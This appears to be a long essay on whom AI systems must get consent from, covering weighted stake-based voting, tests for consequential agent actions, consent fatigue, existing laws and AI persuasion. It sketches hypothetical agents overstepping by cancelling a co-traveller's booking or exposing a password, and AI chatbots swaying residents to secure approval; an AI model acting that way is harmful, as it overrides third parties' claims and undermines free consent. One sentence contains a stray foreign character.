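The objection about marriage comes from Robert Nozick. Four men propose to the same woman, and her answer greatly affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should put it to a vote. Warren says such a vote would violate the self-government that the principle protects. Anna Stilz replies in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* that the suitors surely have the kind of interest Warren describes in marrying the person they love. She thinks organizations have a similar freedom to decide for themselves. Harvard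 rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined, and if those applicants had been given a vote, they could have admitted themselves. Textbook salesmen have a stake in which language the Navajo Nation uses in its schools, but the Nation alone should decide. On her view, justice limits what people and groups may decide for themselves, and within those limits outsiders have no right to a say just because a decision affects them.

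Stilz's point about votes is even more persuasive when applied to consent, because consent waives a claim, and someone without a claim has nothing to waive. A rejected suitor never had a claim to the marriage, but the pedestrian does have a claim not to be put in serious danger without justification. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments from the principle don't specify what is wrong with being affected. A consent rule can meet that objection by requiring consent only from people whose claims are at risk.

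Valentini thinks that decision-makers should usually consider the interests of the people they affect, even those to whom they owe no vote. Some people deserve a hearing even though they aren't affected. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) describes a hypothetical "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth elect and who doesn't care what happens there. If only affected people were stakeholders, the designers of a system that predicts reoffending would have no reason to consult this legislator, although it makes the law. They should consult it because of its office, but it has no claim of its own to waive.

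### Bearing a risk and losing a benefit

In practice, the most important distinction is between people an action endangers and people who would miss out if it didn't happen. Lagerspetz thinks it is clear that only harms can create a right to take part in a decision. He adds that someone must then define harm to exclude trivial losses and "nosy" preferences, such as a religious fundamentalist's distress at what the neighbors do in private.

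Commuters are the easiest group to leave off the list of people who must consent. A driver who would save 50 dollars a year loses that chance if residents of the affected street refuse, but is no worse off than today and has no claim to a faster trip. A patient whose ambulance the new signals would delay does belong on the list, because the danger is serious and new. This distinction is harder to defend if the signals would also prevent two deaths a year on other streets, because the people who would die without them count only as missing a benefit. They have no say under a rule that asks only the newly endangered, which is a good reason not to make every refusal final.

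A competitor can lose far more than a commuter can. Robotaxis, for example, might bankrupt a local taxi firm. But fair competition resembles the suitors' case because the newcomer is acting within its rights, and giving the firm a veto would let established businesses keep new ones out. The firm would have a claim, however, if the newcomer's AI agent broke into its booking system.

It is harder to decide whether displaced workers count. A taxi dispatcher who loses a job to an AI system may suffer a serious and lasting loss, yet employers are generally allowed to end jobs. But the dispatcher has an existing agreement with the employer, and Valentini's discussion of Brexit suggests why that might matter. As an Italian living in Britain, she could vote in neither the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union nor that year's US presidential election. She suspects that the American result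 affected her more, but she found her exclusion from the British vote more troubling. She had moved to Britain on the understanding that she would keep her rights as an EU citizen, and the referendum changed those terms without giving her a say. She concedes that one can dispute whether anyone broke a deal.

A dispatcher who trained for years because the employer assured them of a career could make the same argument. The claim would rest on that assurance, so someone who only hoped to be hired next year would not have it. This is narrower than a right for all workers to veto automation. The case for legally protecting workers who received no assurance is still strong, because the side with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power in it, as Fung and Gray report from Thomas Christiano's chapter. For example, a low-paid worker needs the job more than the employer needs that worker.

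### Votes in proportion to stakes

Once the affected parties are identified, someone has to decide whether they all count equally. *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues for unequal votes, using an example with three people and three proposals. Each person has a large stake in passing a different proposal and a small stake in defeating the other two. With equal votes, every proposal loses two to one. If votes are proportional to stakes, and each person's large stake outweighs the other two people's small stakes combined, all three proposals pass and everyone gets the result they care about most.

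Goodin defends equal votes by arguing that elected representatives decide so many things that people's stakes roughly even out. He accepts that this may fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. It fails for most AI deployments for the same reason, since the people affected can't expect to make up their losses in the next decision.

Farzulla's rule puts the weighting into a formula. Give each affected person a stake, meaning a measure of how much the decision matters to them. An action is authorized when

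(stakes of those who consent) ÷ (stakes of everyone affected) ≥ θ

where θ is a share above zero and no greater than one. His "axiom of consent" is the case θ = 1, where anyone with a stake above zero has a veto, however small the stake. He calls lower values relaxations of the axiom, so a 90 percent majority doesn't amount to everyone's consent.

In the traffic example, 9,900 people gain 50 dollars each, for a combined stake of 495,000 dollars, and 100 people lose 400 dollars each, for a combined stake of 40,000. The losers are 1 percent of the district by headcount but hold 7.5 percent of the 535,000 dollars at stake. If they all refuse and everyone else agrees, the people who agree hold 92.5 percent of the stakes, which is enough at θ = 0.90 but not at θ = 0.95. The table also includes two other ways of defining the affected group, one that adds 6,000 commuters from outside the district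 who would also save 50 dollars each, and one that counts only people whose risk goes up.

| Who counts, and how | Share held by the street's residents | Result at θ = 0.90 | Result at θ = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| The district, one vote each | 1% | authorized | authorized |
| The district, by stake | 7.5% | authorized | blocked |
| The district and commuters, by stake | 4.8% | authorized | authorized |
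| Only people at added risk, by stake | 100% | blocked | blocked |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. Whoever defines the group can settle the result before anyone votes, and an operator who wants approval has a reason to invite the commuters.

Goodin argues that including too many people in a vote does no harm, because those without a stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz considers 1,000 affected people in an electorate with a million unaffected ones, and objects that real voters act on trivial interests and old prejudices. Even if the million did vote at random, their votes would not cancel exactly, and a unanimous thousand would still lose about one time in six. The commuters are a bigger problem because they all have a small stake in the same outcome.

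Weights are also a poor measure of power. At θ = 0.95, 67 of the 100 residents can block the signals, and so can 536 of the people who gain. At θ = 0.90, the whole street can't block them on its own, but it could with 271 of the others. The International Monetary Fund, whose member states have unequal votes, requires an 85 percent majority for major decisions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Leech showing that the United States has much more power in the Fund than its share of the votes suggests, and that its measured power falls steeply as the threshold rises. A higher threshold lets smaller groups block decisions too, so a large share is less of an advantage.

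Warren doubts that the public would ever accept weighted votes, because people regard an equal vote as recognition of their equal worth. He is probably right about general elections. But a vote on one set of traffic signals has much less to do with anyone's standing as a citizen, and equal votes could seem disrespectful to the people who would bear the risk of accidents.

A more serious objection is that weighting still lets small gains add up. With enough commuters, gains of 50 dollars each will outweigh any danger to the street's residents, and Scanlon's test rules out this kind of sum. Farzulla recognizes this and says that protected rights should limit the options before anyone adds up the stakes. If the residents have a right not to be exposed to a serious risk, that limit protects them better than a weight of 7.5 percent.

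### People who cannot answer

Children bear risks too, and a child on the affected street may be in more danger than an adult. Lagerspetz sets the matter aside by restricting the all-affected principle to competent adults, but a consent rule would give different results if it did the same. Suppose that 40 of the street's 100 residents are children, compared with a fifth of the other 9,900. If only adults' stakes count, the street holds 24,000 of 420,000 dollars, and its share of the total drops from 7.5 to 5.7 percent. At θ = 0.93, that drop means the adults' refusal would no longer stop the signals. It is better to keep the children's stakes in the total and let a parent answer for them, though the parent's answer is not the child's consent.

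Future people can't give or refuse consent, even through parents. An AI system that manages a water supply might let a contaminant build up over 80 years. Many of the people this would endanger are not yet born. If their stakes count and nobody can answer for them, the system can't get authorization at θ = 1, or at any θ above 0.80 if they hold 20 percent of the stakes. If their stakes don't count, the danger to them has no effect on whether the system gets authorization.

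Arrhenius, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, mentions that proxies could represent the unborn. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the vote. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007) describes one common defense of democracy, that it is a workable way to combine everyone's interests impartially. A well-informed proxy could help with that. But a proxy can't consent for the unborn because, as Lagerspetz says, people must be able to authorize their representatives, and the unborn cannot.

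A fixed limit would protect future people better than a vote. In her chapter in Fung and Gray's volume, Melissa Lane considers giving every person on earth, perhaps including future generations, a property right in an equal share of the carbon that humanity can safely emit. A similar limit on contamination could bind the water system's operator without anyone having to guess what people in 80 years would say.

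### Who measures the stakes

The traffic calculation used the residents' own estimate of their loss, 400 dollars each. Goodin warns that asking people how much they have at stake invites them to exaggerate, and here a little exaggeration would be enough to change the result. At θ = 0.90, the residents can block the signals if each claims a loss of just over 550 dollars. At θ = 0.95, the people who gain can get the signals approved if each claims 77 dollars instead of 50.

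Angell and Huseby discuss and reject a scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that would give people a reason not to exaggerate their stakes. Everyone would get the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them, so a resident who used a lot of it on the signals would have less left for the next proposal. But a person who faced three serious risks in one year would run short, while someone who faced none could use all their voting power on a minor convenience.

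Alternatively, someone else could measure the stakes. Farzulla would have whoever does this try every plausible set of stakes and report whether the result changes. If each resident's loss could reasonably be anywhere from 300 to 600 dollars, the share of stakes in favor ranges from 94.3 percent down to 89.2 percent, so at θ = 0.90 they should report that the result depends on the measurement.

Measuring in money also leaves out things that matter to people, such as dignity, rights and whether a harm is permanent. It can also favor the rich: if the city values time by people's wages, a well-paid driver's ten minutes count for more than a cleaner's. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money need not mean a strong interest, and that a poor community's traditional way of life could outweigh a billionaire's investment. That is a good reason not to measure interests in dollars, but the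 assessor must then compare a way of life with an investment by judgment.

Even a careful assessor would make moral choices. Suppose each resident's 400-dollar stake reflects only a 1 in 25,000 chance of death each year, with a life valued at 10 million dollars. An assessor who valued a life at 15 million would put each stake at 600 dollars, and at θ = 0.90 the residents would win.

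## Which AI actions would need consent, and when

Most of what an AI agent does puts nobody at risk, and an agent that had to ask before every step would be of little use. A consent rule needs a test for which actions require consent. The operator must be able to apply that test before the agent acts, often with no person watching.

### A test for consequential actions

An operator would have to answer four questions to decide whether an action is consequential and needs other people's consent. Could it harm anyone other than the person who assigned the task? How bad could the harm be? Could somebody undo it? And does the action fall outside what the people affected have already agreed to or can fairly expect?

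If the answer to the first question is no, the other questions don't matter. For example, an agent that wipes the user's own hard drive may cause a severe and permanent loss, but nobody else has a claim to waive.

Either severity or irreversibility can be enough to require consent. A utility can end a power cut in ten minutes, but by then someone on a home ventilator may have died. For irreversibility to count, the harm and not just the act must be hard to reverse, and it must be a harm that someone would reasonably mind. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails harm no one. Shi and DiFranzo make a similar point about software, where restoring an old file does not recall a release that other people have already copied.

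In the fourth question, what people "expect" has to be based on rules or agreements they have accepted. Otherwise, operators could gain permission to cancel strangers' tickets by having agents do it so often that people came to expect it. Someone who joins a shared calendar, for example, can expect colleagues to send invitations, but not to delete other people's appointments.

Anthropic asks Claude to weigh factors including how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are, whether they consented, whether Claude would cause it directly and whether it would happen anyway. A large enough benefit could therefore outweigh a lack of consent, whereas a consent rule would require consent regardless of the benefit.

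In *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent needs consent when its action uses or affects something that belongs to someone else. The agent identifies the owner and asks for consent unless the owner has already authorized the action. They apply this model to Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a feature that allegedly stored data about people's faces without the consent that Illinois law requires. In their model, permission to scan a photo and suggest a name does not cover storing the face data.

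That procedure is easy to program, but it misses people who are at risk but own nothing involved. The city owns its traffic signals, so it could change them without asking anyone on the affected street. Apeiron and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that each thing has only one owner.

### Four cases

Suppose Ben and Maya are traveling on one airline reservation. Ben tells his agent to cancel his trip, and the agent is about to cancel the whole booking. Maya could lose her seat, and the airline may not have another to sell her. The agent can't tell whether she is going on vacation or to a funeral. She agreed to share a booking with Ben, not to let him cancel her flight, so the agent needs her consent. The ownership test could easily go wrong here, because if the airline's records name Ben as the holder, the agent would treat him as the owner and cancel both seats.

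The agent may be able to avoid the problem by splitting the booking and canceling only Ben's seat. Operators should have agents look for a narrower action like this first, because it protects Maya without taking up her time.

An edit to a colleague's code usually doesn't need consent under this test, because the team's software keeps the old version and programmers on a shared project expect others to change their files, normally by proposing the change for review. That changes if accepting the edit automatically sends a new version to customers. Restoring the old code would not undo the effects, and the customers would be most at risk. Neither the colleague nor the user can waive the customers' claims.

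A message about a third person is a harder case. Suppose a landlord's agent tells other landlords that a former tenant, Dana, wrecked her apartment. If this is false, Dana may struggle to rent anywhere, and a correction won't reach everyone who read the message. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) raises a similar concern about an assistant sharing inaccurate and damaging information about someone, which social media may then amplify.

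The message counts as consequential under the four questions, but Dana's consent is the wrong safeguard. If the message were true, she would have strong reason to refuse, and a rule that gave her a veto would also let an abusive manager block a worker's complaint. Dana has no general claim against being discussed, but she does have one against damaging falsehoods, which the agent can respect by checking the facts before it sends anything. She may also have a claim to keep some facts private, such as her medical history, and it makes sense to ask her before sharing those. The test should therefore also require that the action threaten something the person has a claim to.

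Suppose an AI agent that balances a regional power grid must disconnect a neighborhood of 20,000 people within seconds to prevent a wider blackout. The disconnection is consequential because it could lead to deaths, but there is no time to ask the residents for consent. Even with more time, unanimous consent would be unrealistic. If each resident independently had a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be about 1 in 490 million.

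Customers may already expect their utility to cut power to some of them in an emergency, but they have less reason to expect an AI system to choose which neighborhood loses power. The utility could ask them whether they consent to that, but only before it installs the system.

### What people would be agreeing to

An operator can ask people to consent to a single act, a class of acts, a deployment or a whole model. With broader consent, the operator has to ask less often, but people know less about what they are accepting.

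Apeiron and colleagues favor narrow consent. In their model, each consent specifies who gives it, who receives it, the action, the goal and the agreed conditions, and a change to any of these makes it a new consent. A colleague who lets Ben's agent move Tuesday's meeting so Ben can see a dentist hasn't agreed to let it move Wednesday's. People asked about one act at a time know what they are accepting, but they may never see the total risk. As with the system that runs ten million times, they might accept each small risk in a series they would refuse as a whole.

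The colleague could consent once to a class of acts, such as moving any meeting by up to an hour. In an example of standing permission from Apeiron and colleagues, a parent lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep, and the permission still holds although the parent is no longer thinking about it. In their model, the two sides can agree on when a permission expires, and either side can withdraw.

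When people consent to a class of actions, they give up control over the borderline cases. The operator will usually decide whether a particular act belongs to the class, and it benefits from a broad reading. A class such as "routine changes" could cover almost anything, while a period such as an hour is easy to measure.

Consent to a deployment covers everything a system does in one place, such as running a district's traffic signals for a year. The people at risk can consider the combined danger, and the city can identify most of them in advance. But they are agreeing to acts that nobody has described in detail, and a family that moves to the district six months later has had no say.

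The system may also change after residents consent. If the vendor replaces the model that runs the signals and the city treats the old consent as still valid, the residents have in effect agreed to whatever the vendor installs. Jenkins and colleagues raise this problem for safety certification, and want rules on when a one-time check is enough, who watches for changes after deployment, and who can suspend approval after an update or a connection to new tools. Consent to a deployment would need similar rules, including one that sets an expiry date.

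Consent to a model's release would come earliest, when people know least about how the model will be used. The same model might write poems for one operator and schedule surgery for another, so people could agree only to a general level of danger. Consent at this stage makes most sense for risks that nobody can control later. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't recall the copies.

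An operator could combine these. For example, the street's residents might consent to the signal system for a year, within limits on traffic volume and speed, and the city would ask them again before exceeding those limits. They would give up control over ordinary changes to the signals, but probably no one wants to approve each of those.

### Asking before the change

People asked for consent must be able to refuse while refusing can still change what happens. Once Ben's agent has canceled Maya's flight, she can forgive him or accept compensation, but she can't consent retroactively. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checkpoint (a point where the agent must stop for approval or review) comes too late if the agent has already made the payment, sent the message or changed the record.

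To place the checkpoint early enough, the operator has to know which step could cause harm. On a coding project, people usually review an agent's work before merging it into the shared code. That review is early enough if merging is the dangerous step, but too late if the agent has already exposed a password while running its tests.

Suppose instead that Ben wants the agent to move both travelers to a later flight. It might search for seats, hold two, cancel the old booking and pay for the new one. Searching needs nobody's consent, and a free hold probably doesn't either. The agent should ask Maya just before it cancels, when it can tell her the new time and price. If it asked before searching, she would have to decide without knowing either.

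Maya also needs to be able to make a real decision. Jenkins and colleagues describe what people need to oversee an agent, including the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts and the authority to act. They warn that an agent may act faster than a human can review, or may show its supervisor only the final result. The same problems would arise for an affected party. If a message asks Maya only whether she approves a "change to your reservation," she has the authority to answer but lacks the facts she needs to decide. The agent must also wait for her reply and treat silence as a refusal, since otherwise it could gain her consent by asking while she is asleep.

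Waiting may cost Ben money if fares rise, and asking may reveal something private. If his agent asks four colleagues to move a meeting because he has a chemotherapy appointment, it has probably told them more than he wanted. The agent could describe only the effect on the colleagues and leave out the reason, but Apeiron and colleagues make stating a goal part of asking for consent, and people sometimes need to know the purpose. A colleague might happily move a meeting for a medical appointment but refuse to do so for a round of golf.

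### Twenty-four requests a day

Even well-timed requests become a burden if there are too many. Suppose an office agent takes 200 actions a day, and 3 percent of them each affect four people other than the user. The agent would send 24 consent requests a day for those six actions. If all 50 people in an office have such an agent, and the agents affect only people in that office, each person receives an average of 24 requests a day. At two minutes each, answering them properly takes 48 minutes.

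The agents would also spend a lot of time waiting. If each of the four people independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing within an hour, all four will do so only about 66 percent of the time. On a typical day, two of the agent's six actions would still be on hold after an hour.

Asking only about consequential actions would help a great deal. If one in 20 of the actions that affect other people is consequential, the agent sends about six requests in a five-day week. How well this works depends on how accurately the agent identifies consequential actions. Over 250 working days, it takes 1,500 actions that affect other people, 75 of which are consequential. If it misses 10 percent of those 75 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 1,425, seven or eight consequential actions a year would go ahead without consent. Slightly more than half of the actions it asked about would not have needed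 consent, and people would soon learn that most requests don't matter.

Shi and DiFranzo also worry that constant prompts lead people to approve out of habit. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading hasn't given informed consent, and the click waives none of their rights. Adding more prompts could therefore reduce how often people actually consent.

That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. Their own audit didn't observe people approving requests, and they call for experiments that vary when and how an agent asks and measure whether people understand the request and catch errors. Even those results might not apply to affected parties who aren't users. Maya might read more carefully than Ben because it is her flight, but she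 might also ignore a message from somebody else's software or take it for a scam.

### What public documents disclose

It is hard to tell from public sources when agents stop to ask permission. Shi and DiFranzo's audit covered 63 documents from 2020 onward. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each document had to describe a system that could do more than produce a single text reply, in enough detail to assess at least two of the system's functions.

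Under the coding rules, a general promise to keep a human in the loop counted as a clear checkpoint only if the document specified when the human would step in and for which actions. Retrying a failed step did not count as recovery, since repeating a task doesn't repair harm it has already done. The table lists the number of documents in each category.

| What the document showed | Clearly | Partly | Unclear | Absent |
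|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A way to reverse or repair an effect | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A route to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Shi and DiFranzo judged that checkpoints did not apply to one document, and likewise for recovery, so those rows add up to 62.

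The large numbers under "partly" come from documents that mention, for example, human review or rollback without explaining when the review happens or which effects the rollback can undo. Five of the 46 papers clearly described a checkpoint, compared with only one of the 17 other documents, which suggests that researchers aren't simply leaving such details to the companies that build products.

These counts include only what the public can see, and the sample deliberately favored documents with a lot of technical detail, so they don't show that only a tenth of agents have checkpoints. The audit also counted any pause, request or review before a consequential action, whoever was responsible for it, so even the six clear cases may not involve asking the people at risk.

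### What agents owe outsiders now

Agency law gives third parties some protection, mainly when they choose to deal with an agent. As Desai and Riedl explain, the agent owes loyalty to the principal, the person it acts for, and must put the principal's interests ahead of its own. Rules about authority and disclosure protect a third party who makes a contract through the agent. For example, if an agent buys goods without revealing that it is acting for someone else, the seller can hold the agent itself to the deal. This liability gives a human agent a reason to disclose the relationship, but the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter software.

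Desai and Riedl therefore put more trust in technical controls, especially APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. An agent can't buy blueberries from a shop unless the shop's system accepts the order, which gives the shop something close to a veto. But Maya has no interface of her own, and the airline's system may accept Ben's cancellation without her consent.

People who never dealt with the agent mostly have to rely on the law of injuries. Boise State University's textbook chapter *Part 4* illustrates this with a Longfellow poem in which John Alden courts Priscilla on behalf of Captain Standish. The question is whether a pedestrian could sue Standish if Alden injured them by riding too fast on his way to Priscilla. The answer affects who pays after the accident, but it doesn't give the pedestrian a right to stop the ride.

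The law can at least hold an operator responsible for its software. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline refused to honor it and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that defense. Another company's customer-service software also quoted wrong prices, but its chief executive honored them, according to an April 2026 New York Times report cited by Desai and Riedl. In both cases, customers could point to what the software had told them, whereas someone whose booking disappears may not know that an agent was involved.

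The AI companies' own rules go further than contract law because they also cover people who never deal with the model. When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. Canceling Maya's seat would therefore be worse if Ben had only asked Claude to "sort out" his trip than if he had told it to cancel her seat, though Maya would lose her flight either way.

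The comparison with a contractor is a little too favorable, because contractors don't write the building codes they follow, whereas Anthropic wrote these rules and Claude has to judge how they apply. Anthropic also counts it as a fault when Claude checks in more than necessary on simple tasks.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar balance, in which agents fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their side effects. When an action depends on what the user really wants, the Model Spec tells the assistant to consider asking the user a clarifying question. An assistant following these rules might well leave Maya's seat alone, but it would make that decision for her without asking her.

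A consent rule constrains only the AI systems that follow it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution intends, so it may be better to put some checks outside the agent. If the airline's system required a code sent to Maya's phone to cancel her seat, she would have some protection even from an agent whose developer didn't know about the rule.

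## What makes a person's consent valid

Suppose the city texts the 100 residents of the affected street asking whether they accept the AI signals, and all of them say yes. The city may still not have valid consent from all 100. Some residents may have thought the message was a survey. Others may rent from the city and worry that refusing would make them seem difficult. And nobody, including the company that built the system, can predict exactly how the signals will behave in a snowstorm on the night of a big football game.

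### Nine criteria

Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent. The first is visibility, which means that the person must communicate their consent. A city can't act on approval that a resident keeps private. But people can也 send an approval by mistake. If Maya means to decline the new flight but taps "approve," she hasn't consented, even though Ben's agent has her message. Singh borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander: acting without someone's actual consent wrongs them, but the actor is culpable only for acting without believing that the consent exists. Canceling the seat would therefore wrong Maya, but Ben wouldn't be culpable if he believed she had consented.

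The second criterion is that the person must consent freely. If the city threatened to remove the street's only pedestrian crossing unless residents accepted the signals, their agreement would be worth very little. A related criterion is that the person must not be under the other party's power. An employer who asks a warehouse worker to accept AI-driven forklifts may make no threat, but the worker knows the employer could assign them worse shifts for refusing. An independent body could collect the workers' answers and tell the employer only the total, which would make it safer to refuse.

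Three criteria concern the person's state of mind. The person must be mentally fit, understand and intend the agreement, and be attentive. A resident with advanced dementia fails the first criterion, one who mistakes the text for a survey fails the second, and one who answers without reading it fails the third. Singh adds legal conditions, such as a minimum age. An AI system's unpredictability does not make any of these requirements especially hard to meet.

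The remaining two conditions are truth and honesty. The person's beliefs must be "true and complete," and whoever asks for consent must not mislead them. An honest explanation usually gives people the true beliefs they need. But a vendor that tells residents everything it knows about its signals can still leave them with incomplete beliefs, because its own knowledge is incomplete.

### Agreeing to an unknown risk

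Taken literally, the demand for complete beliefs would rule out consent to any AI system whose makers can't fully predict it. It would also rule out consent to the first human trial of a drug, since neither the volunteers nor the researchers know what the side effects will be. The volunteers' consent is still reasonable if the researchers tell them this, start with small doses and let them leave. People can accept a gamble with unknown odds as long as they know the odds are unknown and something limits what they could lose.

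That limit is often missing with AI. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* (2025), an essay about personal data, contrasts AI with surgery, where patients know which procedure they are agreeing to, who will perform it and roughly what to expect. Someone whose recordings train a voice model may be agreeing to an endless range of uses, which the essay calls the "scope problem."

A city could limit an AI system that controls traffic signals by installing separate hardware that never gives two crossing streams of traffic a green light at once, whatever commands the system sends. Residents would then need to understand only the remaining dangers, such as shorter crossing times. Such a limit is much harder to state for an agent that can send email and spend money, so a bystander's general consent to whatever it may do means less.

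An account of the risk should also explain how little can be concluded from a clean record. Suppose the signals have handled a million pedestrian crossings in another city without an injury. If the crossings are independent, that record is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an injury rate of about 3 in a million. A resident who crosses 1,000 times a year might face a risk of injury as high as 1 in 330 each year. A leaflet that mentioned only the million safe crossings would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly conclude that the record rules out a risk this large.

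### Why notice and choice failed

Software companies have asked people for consent for decades, but most of the consent they get wouldn't pass these tests. They rely on a doctrine called *notice and choice*, which Singh traces to Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy. Under this doctrine, a company discloses what it will do with people's information and asks them to agree. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement.

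Click-through consent fails because people can't work out how companies will combine and share their information, and because anyone who needs the software has to accept terms they can't negotiate. Singh also cites Helen Nissenbaum's argument that privacy depends on the context in which people share information. A runner who gives heart-rate data to a fitness app may not know that an insurer could get it. In Singh's terms, the runner's click is visible but probably fails the tests of attention and true belief.

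AI makes the problem worse. According to a paper on automating consent summarized in *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (Cameron, 2018), AI systems draw connections nobody foresaw and can coax information out of people. The paper also points to the "Internet of other people's things," devices that collect information about people who have no relationship with the devices' owners. A pedestrian is in this position when a robotaxi passes. There is no screen to show the pedestrian a notice, and a sign reading "by crossing here you accept AI-controlled traffic" would only repeat the old mistake.

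The biggest change needed is to the consequences of refusing. On a website, refusing usually means going without the service. A resident who refuses the signals should keep the street as it was, since the resident never asked the city for anything. The city also shouldn't be the only one describing the danger, because it wants residents to agree. It could pay for an engineer whom the residents choose.

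### Taking consent back

Notice and choice treats consent as a single event, which doesn't suit AI agents. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to book a restaurant, gives it the user's address, fails to get a table and moves on to another restaurant. The user can cancel the task, but the first restaurant still has the address. They also warn that if someone withdraws consent partway through a task, other agents working on it may continue anyway.

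Suppose Maya agrees in the morning to take a later flight, then changes her mind at noon. By then, Ben's agent has passed the job to the airline's agent, which plans to cancel the old booking at one o'clock. Her withdrawal works only if the airline's agent checks a live record of her consent just before it acts. If it relies on a copy from that morning, she will lose her seat on the original flight.

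Withdrawal is harder still when people share a system. The signals can't follow the old timings for one resident and the new ones for everybody else. Honoring that resident's withdrawal would stop the system for 10,000 people, but ignoring it would leave the resident exposed. The city could limit the street's consent to a year and also agree in advance to suspend the system if serious accidents exceed a set number. It would also need to keep the old signal plans working. Otherwise, by the time residents want to withdraw, the only alternative may be more dangerous than the AI system.

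### Laws that already require agreement

Three existing laws require an individual's agreement to certain uses of AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the rejection of a loan application by software. There are three exceptions: the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or EU or national law authorizes it. A company therefore often doesn't need consent. When it relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human review, state their view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of permitted automated decisions, with explicit consent still among the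 grounds.

Article 22 protects the person a decision is about, such as a loan applicant. It would do little for a pedestrian endangered by a robotaxi, because the robotaxi makes no decision about the pedestrian's rights or status.

Article 61 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the informed consent of medical research. It covers real-world tests of certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. Participants must agree beforehand, after learning the test's purpose, conditions and expected length, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. They can leave at any time without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage. The main exception is for law enforcement, where a test may go ahead without consent if asking would make the test impossible, the test does not harm the people involved, and their data are deleted afterward. Under the Act's timetable,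 the rule took effect on August 2, 2026.

The Act's high-risk category includes safety components used in managing road traffic, so Article 61 could apply to a trial of AI traffic signals. But it protects people who "participate" in a test, and it's unclear whether someone who just crosses the road is participating. The consent requirement also ends with the trial, so people could have a right to refuse six months of testing but not the 20 years of ordinary use that follow.

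The American rule on phone calls protects people who aren't users of the AI. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) describes how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled on February 8, 2024, that existing limits on artificial and prerecorded voices apply to AI-generated voices. A telemarketer needs the recipient's prior written consent to use such a voice, even if a live agent controls it during the call. Some other calls require only "prior express consent," with exceptions for emergencies and certain other calls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI*.

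The Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC for a further exception that would let political callers use artificial voices on cellphones without consent (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The group argues that this would help campaigns reach more voters, in more languages. Opponents point to the 2024 primary in New Hampshire, when thousands of voters got a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The request was still pending on October 20, 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

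The FCC has also changed how people withdraw consent. From November 25, 2026, a company may treat an opt-out from one kind of informational call as covering only that kind (Gayed, 2026, *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*). This is useful for someone who wants to stop payment reminders but still get fraud alerts. But companies may also name a single method for opting out, so replying "stop" to a text might not count.

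### Consent won by persuasion

An operator that needs thousands of people's consent will probably use an AI system to ask for it, and AI systems are now very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

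The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

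Under a threshold rule, a difference of 20 people can decide the outcome. Suppose all 100 residents oppose the signals, and the city needs people with 95 percent of the stakes to agree. Sixty-seven refusals are enough to stop the signals. If a chatbot changed 48 minds, 52 refusals would remain and the signals would go ahead. If human canvassers changed 24 to 34 minds, 66 to 76 refusals would remain, which is nearly always enough to block them. This is only an illustration, because residents are probably harder to sway about accidents outside their own homes than survey participants are about national policy.

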